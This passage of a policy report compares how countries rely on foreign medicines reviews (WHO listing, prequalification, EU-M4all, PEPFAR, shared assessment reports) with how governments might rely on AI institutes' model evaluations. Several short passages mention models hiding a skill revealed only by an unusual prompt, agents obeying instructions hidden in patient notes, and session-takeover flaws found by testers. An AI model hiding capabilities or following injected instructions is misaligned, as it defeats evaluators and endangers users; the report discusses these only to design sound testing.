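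The strongest objection is that AI results depend much more on the tester's skill than chemical test results do. Two competent laboratories that follow the same guideline should get similar results from the same chemical. But an AI evaluator who gives a model poor tools or too little time may honestly record a failure on a task that the model would have completed for a better evaluator. Good laboratory practice would catch invented results but could easily miss this kind of mistake. A fixed test method would make evaluators more consistent, but it could go out of date within months as models and their tools improve.

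Secrecy also makes test records harder to share for AI than for chemicals. A chemical company holds its own study reports and can send them to every regulator, but full records of an AI cyber test might include working attacks, which an institute would be reluctant to send to dozens of governments. The countries with the fewest experts, which most need help, would also be the least able to interpret the records if they got them.

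Governments without testers should therefore ask for more than the OECD scheme provides. They need the test results and the evaluator's assessment of what the results mean and how much the tests could have missed. This is reliance on an assessment report that includes the accepted data. Governments with their own testers could start with the data alone, and would learn from each other's records which evaluators to trust. Governments could not recognize each other's decisions until their AI institutes begin making them.

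## How a reviewing authority is judged fit to be relied on

A government that cannot review medicines usually cannot judge other reviewers either. For about twenty years, small regulators and international buyers dealt with this by trusting a short list of "stringent regulatory authorities". Since 2022, WHO has been replacing that list with one based on its own assessments.

### The old label

The label "stringent" came from medicines purchasing. WHO (2021) traces its use to 2003 and its first published definition to 2008, from the Global Fund, which pays for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria treatment in poorer countries. The Global Fund counted an authority as stringent if it belonged to the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH, now the International Council for Harmonisation), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements for medicines. Certain ICH observers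 also qualified, as did regulators with a binding mutual recognition agreement with a member. In 2017 a WHO expert committee limited the label to authorities that had these ties before 23 October 2015, when ICH became a Swiss association and opened to more regulators. The committee intended this limit to apply only until WHO had a better method.

A lot of funding depended on whether a regulator was labelled stringent. *WHO's new scheme to globally recognize regulatory authorities* (Ravelo, 2022) reported that the Global Fund would pay only for products that WHO had prequalified or a stringent authority had approved. The Asian Development Bank used a similar criterion for its $9 billion COVID-19 vaccine facility. A manufacturer whose home regulator lacked the label needed prequalification or a foreign approval, however good that regulator was.

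ICH had no mandate to check how well its members reviewed medicines, and *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (Broojerdi, Salvati and colleagues, 2024) lists several other complaints about the "stringent" label. A regulator that improved after 2015 could not earn it. The label covered everything an authority did, so an agency with excellent drug reviewers and poor vaccine inspectors would have counted as stringent in both areas. Most of the authorities that held it were in rich northern countries. WHO staff wrote the study, and WHO paid for it and runs the system that replaced the label, but readers can confirm most of these complaints from the label's definition.

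### How WHO assesses a regulator

WHO now assesses regulators in two stages. The first uses the Global Benchmarking Tool, a questionnaire introduced in 2016 that covers the national regulatory system as a whole and a regulator's eight functions. Javier Guzman and his co-authors count 268 sub-indicators in it and say the formal process takes two to five years. The result is a maturity level from 1 to 4. A country at level 1 has some elements of a regulatory system, and one at level 2 performs the essential functions only partially. At level 3 the system is stable and well-functioning, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. WHO estimated in 2025 that two-thirds of its member states' regulators were below level 3.

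Toh, Lim and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of the process in *From benchmarking to global leadership*. They work for Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, so they write from the perspective of a candidate that passed. About 50 staff spent some 11,000 hours preparing, roughly six years of one person's work, and sent WHO nearly 1,000 documents. Seventeen assessors from foreign regulators and six WHO representatives then questioned them by video for ten days in autumn 2021. WHO announced in February 2022 that Singapore had reached level 4 for medicines, the first country to do so.

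Benchmarking mostly shows that a regulator has the laws, procedures and people it needs. A WHO official told Broojerdi and colleagues that benchmarking was never meant to assess performance or guide purchases. WHO therefore added a performance evaluation, described in its *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities*. To be eligible, an authority must be at level 3 overall and meet the level 4 indicators for the functions it wants listed.

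In the performance evaluation, assessors examine the regulator's actual work. In Singapore, they shadowed inspectors on visits to clinical trials, visited two public hospitals to see how side effects were monitored, and read the files on two marketing applications and two clinical trial applications. Four files is a small sample, and the assessors chose them from lists that the authority had drawn up. They could read the files only on the authority's laptops, on its premises, because companies worried about their trade secrets. WHO did not observe factory inspections and relied instead on Singapore's membership of an international scheme of inspectorates, which it accepts as sufficient evidence.

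WHO listed Singapore's authority for six functions in October 2023 but withheld the listing for market surveillance, because the authority did not regularly sample medicines from retail pharmacies, which the authority considered low-risk. The authority started sampling there, found no medicine that failed, and received that listing in May 2024. It had apparently been right about the risk, but countries that rely on it now have test results to support that judgment. Toh and colleagues do not describe assessors counting how many of the authority's past approvals had turned out to be mistakes.

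An advisory group then checks whether WHO's recommendation follows from the findings. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Regulatory Systems Strengthening (TAG-RSS)*, the group consists of 20 unpaid experts from all six WHO regions. A WHO official told Broojerdi and colleagues that politicians and manufacturers put a lot of pressure on WHO to list their national regulators for the sake of trade, so some protection of this kind seems necessary.

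WHO lists an authority for particular products and functions. Indonesia's listing, for example, covers its regulation of vaccines (The Jakarta Post, *BPOM's global recognition*, 2026). A UN purchasing agency complained to Broojerdi and colleagues that it was hard to keep track of which authorities were listed for what. This is a real drawback, but the old blanket label was simpler only because it didn't specify products and functions.

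A first listing lasts five years. After WHO renews it, the listing has no expiry date and WHO monitors the authority continuously. If a change causes enough concern, WHO re-evaluates the issue in question, and if it removes an authority from the list, it publishes the reasons. Users of the list remain responsible for deciding whether to rely on it.

### Who is on the list

Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first regulators on the list for medicines, in October 2023. WHO added the US FDA and the European medicines network in May 2024. PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported the listing of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in August 2025, and Australia and Indonesia followed in December. According to WHO (2025), this brought the total to 41 authorities from 39 countries, most of them members of the European network. Indonesia's agency was the first from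 a middle-income country to be listed on its own. In August 2026, WHO's website still showed the December edition of the list.

With Australia's listing, every former stringent authority had moved to the new system. This is only weak evidence that the old label had picked the right authorities. Rogério Gaspar, WHO's director of regulation and prequalification, told Ravelo in 2022 that some of them might need only a "light audit". Failing the FDA would also almost certainly have disrupted medicine purchasing around the world. The new system has so far made the most difference to countries the old label left out, such as Singapore and Indonesia.

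For medical devices, WHO has temporarily gone back to something like the old method. The interim list in WHO (2026), dated 1 July, has twelve entries, including the United States, China, Russia and the European network. WHO compiled it from the device regulators it already recognised and the management committee members of an international regulators' forum. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, described the twelve as having demonstrated effective oversight, but WHO has not yet put them through the new evaluation. The interim list will expire five years after WHO publishes its guidance on that evaluation.

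### When a trusted regulator changes

The FDA's circumstances have changed since WHO listed it. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). HHS's *Fact sheet US withdrawal from the World Health Organization* reports that the country has ended its funding, recalled its staff and left WHO's committees and technical working groups. Staff cuts also affected roughly a fifth of the FDA's workforce, according to *Ripple effects*, a blog post from GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research.

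Losing experienced colleagues might make FDA reviewers less competent or only slower, but the US withdrawal from WHO does not itself make them less competent. GHTC warned that countries could face delays and that some regulators might reconsider how far they rely on the FDA. PharmTech (2026) reported a related concern that American and WHO standards would diverge.

Relying authorities have shown little visible reaction so far. No regulator appears to have publicly dropped the FDA as a reference, and WHO put the FDA on its interim device list five months after the American withdrawal. Some regulators may have reacted quietly, for instance by asking companies for the European assessment of the same medicine instead. Others may not have reacted because their laws name the FDA, or because they cannot tell whether its reviews have got worse. Any recent decline would also not affect reviews that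 the FDA completed earlier, such as those from 2019.

WHO's rules allow it to re-evaluate the FDA, and the agency's loss of a fifth of its staff seems reason enough at least to ask questions. But an evaluation needs the agency's files and its staff's cooperation, which WHO may struggle to get now that the United States has left the organization. Under WHO's policy, the listing process begins with a request from a member state, and WHO's operating principles do not cover a state that leaves. On the usual five-year term, the FDA's listing would come up for renewal in 2029.

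The same problem could arise in Latin America. PAHO has treated Argentina's regulator as a regional reference authority since 2011, and GHTC's *At risk of retreat* warns that Argentina's retreat from WHO could weaken cooperation there. A relying authority can partly protect itself by using more than one reference authority and checking when each review took place.

### The contaminated syrups in The Gambia

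On 21 June 2022 a shipment of children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals entered The Gambia, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. Over the next five weeks a specialist at the country's only teaching hospital saw an unusual number of children with acute kidney injury. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) traced the outbreak to medicines that probably contained a toxic industrial solvent. WHO warned about four syrups on 5 October (Chopra, Attia and colleagues, 2023, *Cough syrups*). Contaminated syrups killed more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* (Wilder, Halabi and Gostin, 2025).

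A Gambian parliamentary inquiry heard that inspectors had found the syrups satisfactory on arrival because all the certificates were in order. The certificates of analysis came from the manufacturer. Wilder and colleagues think the papers probably also included an Indian authority's certificate under WHO's scheme for medicines in international trade, although the inquiry's report does not mention one. There is no sign that anyone in The Gambia had read an Indian assessment report, and India's regulator had never held the stringent label. The case therefore shows the danger of trusting an exporting country's paperwork when nobody has assessed the authority behind it, but it is much weaker evidence about reliance on an authority that WHO has examined.

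A better reference authority might not have prevented the deaths either. An assessment report covers the product's design and the manufacturer's methods, but a factory can still use a contaminated drum of solvent the following year. Laboratory tests can catch this. Officials in the Maldives used a relatively new test to find contaminated syrups from Pakistan on arrival, but Wilder and colleagues say many poorer countries cannot afford it.

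Wilder and colleagues also studied 84 certificates that Indian authorities had issued for medicines bound for Nigeria. All 84 medicines failed Nigeria's tests before shipment. Wilder and colleagues do not explain how the Nigerian agency chose the certificates, so this is not a failure rate for Indian medicines. State authorities had issued all the certificates, although the WHO scheme and Indian law require the national authority to issue them. None of the certificates contained findings from a factory inspection. An official could have noticed both problems without laboratory tests. The WHO scheme has no provision for outsiders to inspect the authorities that issue certificates.

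A developer's own safety report is much like a manufacturer's certificate of analysis, and a statement that an AI institute tested the model is like the exporting country's certificate. A government should ask who has checked the institute. It can also run a small test of its own, such as asking the system the supplier delivers a few dozen questions in the local language. This would not find a hidden ability to write malware, but it might show that the product does not behave as the report describes.

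### What an assessment of AI institutes would measure

Assessors could examine an AI institute in the two stages that WHO uses, starting with its staff and funding. Britain's AI Security Institute should do well in the first stage, since its budget is roughly eight times the American centre's. But an institute may have twenty people who understand cyberattacks and only one chemist. A listing should therefore name the kinds of test that the institute does well, as Indonesia's WHO listing does by specifying vaccines.

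Access is harder to grade. A medicines regulator can refuse an application if the dossier is incomplete, so it normally sees what it needs. An AI institute sees what the developer offers, and the British institute was offered GPT-6 Astra but not Claude Mythos 5.1. A single grade for access would soon be wrong, so it would be more useful to require every evaluation report to state what access the institute had and whether the developer could ask for changes to the text.

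An assessor could check whether an institute's tests work by giving the institute a model whose abilities the assessor already knows. The model might have a skill that it shows only in response to an unusual prompt, and the institute would have to find that skill. AI researchers already run such exercises, called auditing games. This would be a stronger check than reading four files, and an assessor could repeat it every year. It would not show whether a model that succeeds on a simulated company network could attack a real one.

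Public funding helps an institute stay independent of developers, but one that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model may still hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about the current one. To check for this, an assessor could interview former staff and compare drafts with published reports, if the institute allowed it.

Both institutes are also part of their governments. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, dropped "Safety" when it became CAISI in 2025, and has since taken a third name. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. A new mandate can change which tests an institute runs and which results it publishes, although renaming an institute does not make its results wrong. The FDA is also part of a government department, so an assessor should not expect complete separation, but should find out whether a minister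 can stop or alter a report. The British institute gets some outside scrutiny because its director answers questions in Parliament, but foreign governments cannot see the classified American benchmarks.

The most valuable measure of an institute would be how often its findings prove right. If it reported in March that a model could not carry out a certain kind of attack, and criminals used the model for that attack in June, an assessor should count a miss. False alarms would be harder to count, because a developer may strengthen its safeguards after a warning and so prevent the harm. To keep such a record, institutes would have to date their findings, make them fairly specific, and show them to assessors, including the secret ones. On the public evidence, Britain's institute looks well equipped, but outsiders cannot really tell how often either institute is right.

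### Who could do the listing

WHO's list matters because large buyers use it. WHO can also borrow assessors from dozens of regulators, and it has a mandate from its member states. No organisation has all three of these advantages for AI.

The international network of AI institutes has most of the expertise, but its members would be assessing one another. That does not necessarily rule it out, since medicines inspectorates do the same and WHO accepts the result. The OECD may be a better choice. It already has visiting teams for its chemicals scheme and could borrow AI testers from national institutes to form similar teams. It would still need the agreement of its members, including the United States, and institutes willing to open their files.

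WHO's timetable would be too slow for AI. Singapore joined the pilot in October 2019 and received its full listing in May 2024, and the American institute has had three names in less time. A listing for AI institutes should probably last a year, and lapse early if the institute gets a new mandate or loses access to a major developer. Only a few institutes are worth assessing for now, so a small group of governments could pay for a first round without waiting for a global organisation. They could start with Britain's institute, since the British government has just offered to share its work.

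## Reviews carried out for other countries: prequalification, EU-M4all and PEPFAR

Even an excellent review may not settle whether another country should use a medicine, because the balance of benefit and risk depends on who takes it and what alternatives they have. Some trusted reviewers therefore assess products mainly for use abroad. WHO does this through prequalification, and European, American and Swiss regulators each have their own scheme.

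### Benefit and risk in different places

A Belgian and a Malawian reviewer could agree on every figure in a vaccine trial and rightly reach opposite decisions, because the benefit depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a malaria vaccine prevents half of all severe cases and causes one serious reaction in every 100,000 children. Where one child in 100 would get severe malaria in a year, vaccinating 100,000 children would prevent about 500 cases and cause one serious reaction. In Belgium, it would prevent almost no cases and still cause one reaction.

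Opinions from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can take account of where a medicine will be used. EMA backed the malaria vaccine Mosquirix on the condition that official recommendations take account of malaria in each area. It also once backed Hemoprostol, a drug for severe bleeding after childbirth, for situations where intravenous oxytocin is not available. Hemoprostol might save lives in a rural clinic that has no oxytocin, although a hospital that stocks oxytocin would have little use for it.

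Some useful medicines would never get a European review through the ordinary approval process. For example, sleeping sickness is an African disease, so a company that develops a treatment has little commercial reason to apply for approval in Europe. If it doesn't apply, African regulators have no European report to rely on.

### WHO prequalification

WHO began prequalifying vaccines in 1987 to guide UN agencies that buy them, and added medicines in 2001. It publishes invitations that list the products it wants to assess, and any manufacturer of a listed product can apply. According to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, assessors review the dossier and check that the factories and the organisations that ran the clinical studies meet WHO's standards. If a stringent authority has already approved the medicine, the manufacturer can ask for a shorter assessment.

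A full assessment of a finished medicine costs the manufacturer $27,500, plus $22,000 a year after the product's first 12 months on the list. The shorter assessment costs $6,600, plus $5,500 a year. WHO can waive the annual fee for products that earn little, such as some tuberculosis drugs and children's formulations. Industry began to pay much more of the cost after 2016, when WHO agreed a plan to raise an extra $20 million a year in fees (Brennan, 2016, *WHO to Add $20m in Industry Fees to Keep Prequalification Program Sustainable*). Donors such as the Gates Foundation and the Global Fund also support the department that runs the programme. WHO charges the application fee whatever the outcome, but it collects annual fees only on products that pass, which gives it a small financial interest in passing them.

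WHO lists successful products publicly. After a full assessment, it also publishes a summary of its findings, once it has agreed with the manufacturer which trade secrets to leave out. In 2025 it prequalified 29 finished medicines, three biotherapeutic products and 12 active ingredients, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). More than 1,700 products of all kinds have been prequalified since the programme began.

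The department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 as donors cut funding. Its plan for 2025–2028 supports a long-term move away from prequalification and towards capable national and regional regulators. This aim makes sense, but most national regulators are still below maturity level 3, so many countries will need the programme for years.

### The European procedure for medicines used elsewhere

Article 58 of the EU's 2004 medicines regulation allows EMA, in cooperation with WHO, to give a scientific opinion on a medicine intended for markets outside the EU. EMA renamed the procedure EU-Medicines for all, or EU-M4all, in 2017. It covers products for diseases of major public health interest, such as HIV, malaria and dengue.

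The company first asks EMA whether its product is eligible and names the countries where it wants to sell it. EMA consults WHO before answering and does not charge for this step (EMA, 2025). The company then pays the same application fees as it would for a European approval, which the European Union set in 2024 at €865,200 for a new active substance and €177,900 for a generic. Non-commercial applicants pay half, according to EMA's *Fees for human medicines*.

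EMA's usual scientific committee does the assessment, and WHO can nominate experts and observers from the target countries to take part. The experts receive part of the dossier, comment on drafts of the assessment report and may attend the committee's meetings. They sign confidentiality undertakings and declare their financial interests, as European experts do, but they cannot vote. The committee has 210 days to complete the assessment, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

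The scientific standards are the same as for European medicines, but the committee weighs benefit and risk for the population that will use the product. The company must also adapt its side-effect monitoring plans to the health systems of the countries where it will be used. EMA publishes a report within two months of the opinion, and each country then makes its own decision. WHO can add the product to its prequalified list without another review.

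EMA's records for July 2026 show 18 positive opinions since 2004, of which 12 were still in force. A company can give up an opinion it no longer wants to maintain, so a withdrawal does not mean that the medicine was unsafe. *Understanding EU-M4all* (Harvey, 2025), by EMA's head of international affairs, reports that the opinions had led to about 400 national authorisations in more than 115 countries by November 2025. Five years earlier the total was 142 authorisations in 91 countries, according to EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union*.

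### American tentative approval and the Swiss procedure

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is the US government's programme against HIV in other countries, and it buys large quantities of medicine. When it began, manufacturers abroad could supply cheap copies of HIV drugs that were still under patent in the United States. To let PEPFAR buy these copies, the FDA used tentative approval, which it gives to a product that meets American standards but cannot yet be sold in the United States because of patents or other intellectual property rights.

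PEPFAR buys only HIV medicines that the FDA has approved or tentatively approved (FDA, 2022), so manufacturers had a strong reason to apply. The FDA's own reviewers assess the applications, and their work is paid for partly by the government and partly by industry fees. For a priority product such as a new children's formulation, the FDA may aim to decide within six months instead of ten. WHO also includes these medicines in its lists of quality-assured drugs.

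An FDA study counted 260 applications under PEPFAR. The agency had approved 216 of them, covering 272 drugs. According to ContagionLive's *FDA Releases Analysis of HIV Drug Approval Program for Low-Income Countries*, companies had kept 184 of those approvals active, and new applications were declining. The FDA did not need to tailor most of these reviews to African patients, because the main question about a copy of an established drug is whether it works as well as the original, and that depends fairly little on where the patient lives.

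Switzerland's procedure is much smaller. Swissmedic, the national regulator, runs Marketing Authorisation for Global Health Products under an agreement with the Gates Foundation and the Swiss development agency. A company applies for an ordinary Swiss authorisation, and experts from WHO and from regulators in poorer countries take part in the assessment. Those regulators should then reach their own decisions within 90 days of receiving the dossier.

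The first product to pass, in May 2020, was a drug to prevent bleeding after childbirth. Experts from Uganda, Kenya, Tanzania, South Sudan, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ethiopia took part, according to Swissmedic (2020). The third product, which Swissmedic (2025) announced in July 2025, was a malaria medicine for babies weighing 2 to 5 kg.

The Swiss procedure's three products in five years are far fewer than PEPFAR's 216 applications. One likely reason is that a large buyer insisted on the FDA's review, whereas nobody has to use the Swiss procedure. But PEPFAR mostly attracted generics, and companies develop far fewer new medicines for poor countries, so the Swiss total would probably have been low anyway.

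### Lenacapavir for HIV prevention

Lenacapavir, made by Gilead Sciences, is an injection that protects people against HIV for six months. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025. WHO recommended it in mid-July, according to UNAIDS (2025), and EMA gave a positive EU-M4all opinion on 24 July.

Experts from WHO and the national regulators of Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uganda, Vietnam, Zambia and Zimbabwe took part in EMA's review. EMA finished in 120 days instead of 210. Harvey attributes the speed to strong trial results, Gilead's quick answers and the agency's earlier experience with the same drug as an HIV treatment. A less familiar medicine with mixed results would probably have taken longer.

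On 6 October 2025, 74 days after EMA's opinion, WHO prequalified lenacapavir tablets, which people take when they start the injections. It prequalified the injection at the same time through a new expedited route, according to AVAC (2025), an HIV prevention campaign group. South Africa, Zimbabwe and Zambia then approved lenacapavir, according to VOI's *WHO Encourages The Use Of Lenacapavir To Prevent HIV Infection*.

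All three countries had sent experts to the European review, which may have helped them decide quickly. But their severe HIV epidemics would have given them good reason to hurry anyway, so this case cannot show how much difference the experts made.

Tarrafeta (2025), in *Prequalifying the Qualified*, asked what prequalification added for lenacapavir, which American and European regulators had already approved. It probably added little scientifically, but national regulators can now register the drug through WHO's collaborative procedure, which gives them access to fuller reports. Prequalification should matter more for generic versions, if their makers do not go to the FDA or EMA first.

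### What an AI evaluation for another country would contain

An evaluation made for a particular country could fill part of the gap between what AI institutes test and what most governments have to decide.

Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants a frontier model to advise nurses in rural clinics. It needs to know whether the model follows Zambia's treatment guidelines and recommends drugs that the clinics stock. It would learn almost nothing about this from a British test of whether the model can help build a chemical weapon. Testers would instead ask the model questions in Bemba, Nyanja and English, including sentences that mix languages as people do in conversation. They would also connect the model to a copy of the clinics' record system and check whether it opened files it didn't need or obeyed instructions hidden in a patient's notes.

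Zambia might want a separate evaluation of the threat from attackers. An institute could test whether the model can break into the software that runs the country's power grid, including old versions that richer countries have replaced. The results would help engineers decide what to repair first.

Local experts would do more in an AI evaluation than they do at EMA, where they comment on trials that a company has already run. British testers who do not speak Bemba could not write the questions or mark the answers, so Zambian nurses and linguists would have to produce part of the evidence. Their work would also teach a few local officials how an evaluation works.

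The power grid test is riskier for Zambia than a medicines review because it would give the institute a list of weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, and the institute belongs to a government that has intelligence agencies. EMA cannot do Zambia much harm with what it learns about Zambian patients. Zambia could supply a simplified copy of the system, which would make the test less realistic, or borrow the institute's tools and run them in Zambia if it had the engineers.

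### Who would do it, and who would pay

EMA can do this work because Article 58 gives it a mandate and companies pay its fees. AI institutes are in a weaker position. The American centre has a small budget and works to its own government's priorities, which leaves little for other countries. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but they exist to enforce EU law. Britain's institute has the most money, and the prime minister's offer to share its expertise is the closest any of them has to a mandate, although the offer came without details. An institute may already have tested a model for an ally without the public knowing, since neither government would have much reason to announce it.

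Britain would also benefit from such work. A criminal in Manchester can type a request in Bemba, or have software translate it, so a safeguard that fails in Bemba is a weakness in Britain too. Some of the industrial software in Zambian power stations probably also runs in British ones. But advice on Zambian treatment guidelines would not benefit British taxpayers in this way, and someone else would have to fund that part.

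Most of the money for the medicines schemes comes from manufacturers who want to sell their products. AI developers can already sell to most governments without an outside evaluation, so they have no similar reason to pay for one or to provide access. PEPFAR made the FDA's review a condition of purchase, and a condition like that could give AI developers a reason to do both. Zambia is too small to impose one alone, but a development bank that finances government computer systems, or a group of health ministries buying together, could pay only for models that a named institute had evaluated for the intended use. A frontier developer could easily afford a fee as high as EMA's.

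The buyers would still have less bargaining power than PEPFAR had, because PEPFAR could choose among many generics manufacturers that wanted its orders. Only a few companies make frontier models, and they might give up a modest contract rather than give another evaluator access. An institute could avoid this problem at first by testing a model whose weights anyone can download, since it would not need the developer's permission. A ministry with a small budget might well prefer such a model anyway.

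## Abridged approval in African countries and the sharing of full assessment reports

A regulator cannot rely on a foreign review it hasn't read, but the full review usually contains trade secrets. WHO's collaborative registration procedure gets the full review to regulators who would otherwise see only the public version. One branch of the procedure covers products that WHO has prequalified, and another covers products that a stringent authority has approved. The second branch is the better comparison for AI because one regulator has to let others read its work.

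By November 2025 regulators had signed 68 agreements to take part in this branch, covering 65 countries, most of them African, and the Caribbean Community. Roldão Santos (2025), in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, also counted 243 registrations since the branch began.

### How a full report reaches a national regulator

According to WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), the manufacturer writes two letters to the reference authority. One permits the authority to give named regulators all data on the product, including trade secrets, and promises not to hold the authority liable for any resulting harm. The other asks for permission to pass on the authority's reports. Both are necessary because the company owns the data and the authority owns the review.

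In WHO's example, the European Medicines Agency normally answers within 10 days. The company must name every regulator that will receive the reports and remove personal information. The reference authority also verifies a summary of the product's composition, specifications and factories. It should supply these documents within 30 days, and the company then has 90 days to apply to the national regulators.

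Each national regulator will already have signed an undertaking to use the reports only for registering and supervising the product. It may share them only with people who need them for that work and are bound by confidentiality. If a national law requires disclosure, the regulator must tell the company and the reference authority immediately so that they can object. The undertaking has no end date, whereas WHO's promise of confidentiality to the company lasts five years.

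The company and the reference authority may still redact some sentences if they can justify it, but must tell the regulator what kind of information is missing and why. In the 2018 version, the company organised the transfer of the reports. WHO now collects them and puts them on a secure website for contacts each regulator has named.

The regulator has 30 days to decide whether to use the procedure for an application. It can accept the foreign findings, verify them or reassess them. WHO recommends checking that the product is the same as the one approved abroad, then reviewing only what depends on the country, including the label and the risk management plan. The company may add a "bridging report" on local conditions, such as whether the people in the trials resembled local patients or whether the drug interacts with common local foods.

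WHO's 2018 text gives the regulator 90 calendar days of regulatory time to decide. The clock starts only when the regulator has both a valid application and the confidential reports, and it stops while the company answers questions. If the application arrives on 1 March, the reports arrive on 1 April, and the company takes 40 days to answer a question, the regulator has until 9 August to decide. If it takes longer, it has to give reasons but faces no penalty.

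The company then tells WHO the outcome, including whether the regulator departed from the reference decision. The company must also send the regulator any relevant change within 30 days of the reference authority approving it, and the regulator has another 30 days to decide on it. The regulator also learns of suspensions and urgent safety restrictions through the company. Because a company may be slow to report bad news about its own product, a careful regulator would also check the reference authority's website.

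Gilead used the procedure for lenacapavir, the HIV prevention drug, in 11 African countries in late 2025. Zambia approved it in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18. Roldão Santos gives no decision dates for the other nine, which include Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia. South Africa has also signed up to the procedure but handled lenacapavir under its national one. It received the application in March 2025, while the European review was still under way, and approved the drug at the end of October.

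WHO's web page *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities* now gives a deadline of 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, up from about 13 weeks in 2018. GMP Platform's *《更新》【参考】 WHO/パブコメ用作業文書4点* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WHO published a draft procedure for medicines approved by WHO-listed authorities. If WHO adopts it, regulators could presumably use reports from countries such as Singapore, whose regulator was never classed as a stringent regulatory authority.

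### Why the public version is not enough

WHO's main argument for sharing full reports is that public ones normally lack the detail a regulator needs to reach a decision. The missing detail is mostly about manufacturing. WHO's summary form marks as confidential the names of the ingredient suppliers, the limits on impurities, the exact formula and the production method. Without these, a regulator in Lusaka cannot tell whether the tablets in the local application are the ones European reviewers assessed.

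The case for full reports is weaker for the clinical evidence, because European public reports discuss the trials at length and a competent reader can learn a lot from them. WHO's 2018 document is inconsistent on this point. Its main text calls for detailed reports, while a table in an appendix lists public ones as preferable because they contain everything useful except information that would give a competitor an advantage.

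Drug companies also want regulators to start with the public version of an assessment report. In December 2025 IFPMA, the trade body for research-based drug companies, proposed in *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* that regulators use a confidential report only if no public one exists or they find the public one insufficient. The industry has an interest in limiting how many offices hold its secrets, since a leak could help a local manufacturer copy a product. But the proposal lets the regulator decide whether the public report is sufficient, so it is fairly close to what WHO already does.

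A manufacturer can block disclosure by withholding its consent or by leaving a country off the list. It can also withdraw a product from the procedure later, in which case the regulator must stop using the reports and destroy any copies outside its official archive. A reference authority can also refuse to share its reports. WHO welcomes any stringent authority that can share them, but Roldão Santos names only eight participants: the European Medicines Agency and the regulators of Australia, Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. The US FDA is not among them, so a national regulator cannot count on this route for a medicine that only the FDA has reviewed.

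WHO's shorter prequalification route created a similar gap, because WHO does not produce a full assessment of its own that it could share. National regulators therefore could not use the collaborative procedure for products prequalified this way, according to WHO's *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025). WHO's remedy is a pilot, which again depends on the reference authority agreeing to share its unredacted reports.

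### National rules in South Africa, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda

African regulators also have their own abridged pathways, which differ in how much of the foreign review the regulator needs to see. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, recognises authorities that include the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and the British and Japanese regulators. *How could more efficient use of reliance improve access to quality, affordable* (Gray, 2025) describes two of SAHPRA's options. In an abridged review, its evaluators work from a recognised authority's full report instead of evaluating all the company's data. In a verified review, they mostly check the information in the application and evaluate even less.

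SAHPRA's *Reliance Guideline* (2021) allows the regulator to rely on a foreign review for the clinical part of an application and examine quality itself, or the reverse. The guideline also deals with unredacted reports and a "letter of access", which in medicines regulation normally means the owner's written permission to consult its documents, so company consent matters under South Africa's own rules too.

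The *FDA Reliance Policy* of Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority (FDA) lets the agency rely on the approval of any well-resourced regulator, either case by case or when a company asks. The agency takes account of differences in patients and conditions of use. Under its *Guidelines on Registration of UK Generics*, a company that can prove its generic is approved in Britain has to meet only four of the ten usual requirements and declare that its product is the same as the one approved in Britain. It does not have to supply a factory certificate or the manufacturer's test results for three batches. Instead, inspectors periodically sample shipments at the port. Sterile products cannot use this route.

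Ghana's approach seems sensible for simple generics. The contaminated syrups in The Gambia arrived with certificates of analysis from the manufacturer, so Ghana probably loses little by dropping them and gains more from sampling the shipments. Accepting proof of approval alone would be much riskier for a new vaccine.

Nigeria offers an alternative route for medicines, vaccines and diagnostics that a stringent authority has already reviewed, according to NAFDAC's *Guidelines For Registration And Related Activities Of Drugs Vaccines And In Vitro*. Rwanda is more cautious. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines on Reliance for Regulatory Decision Making* (2022) describe reliance as a non-routine alternative that the authority may use when it considers this necessary, so a company cannot be sure that Rwanda will accept a foreign review even if it supplies the full report.

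A government could vary its demands for AI in the same way. It might accept proof that an institute had tested the model for a tool that translates road signs, but it would need the full report for a system that advises on benefit claims.

### What AI institutes publish and what they keep back

In late 2024 the British and American AI institutes published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The institutes gave scores for tasks in cybersecurity, biology and software, and warned that the tests had been short. The British institute had said earlier that year that it would publish only selected results, leave out proprietary and security-sensitive details, and keep parts of its methods secret so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

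Developers receive more detail about evaluators' findings than the public does. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. The company fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The public learned of this work because OpenAI chose to describe it, in outline and after fixing the agent's flaws.

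It is much harder to know what an institute may pass to other governments. When the American centre announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it said it would work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. It did not publish the agreements, so an official in a third country could not tell whether they allowed the centre to share a full report. Even with a developer's consent, the centre might be unable to share results from the National Security Agency's classified benchmarks, because a developer cannot waive official secrecy.

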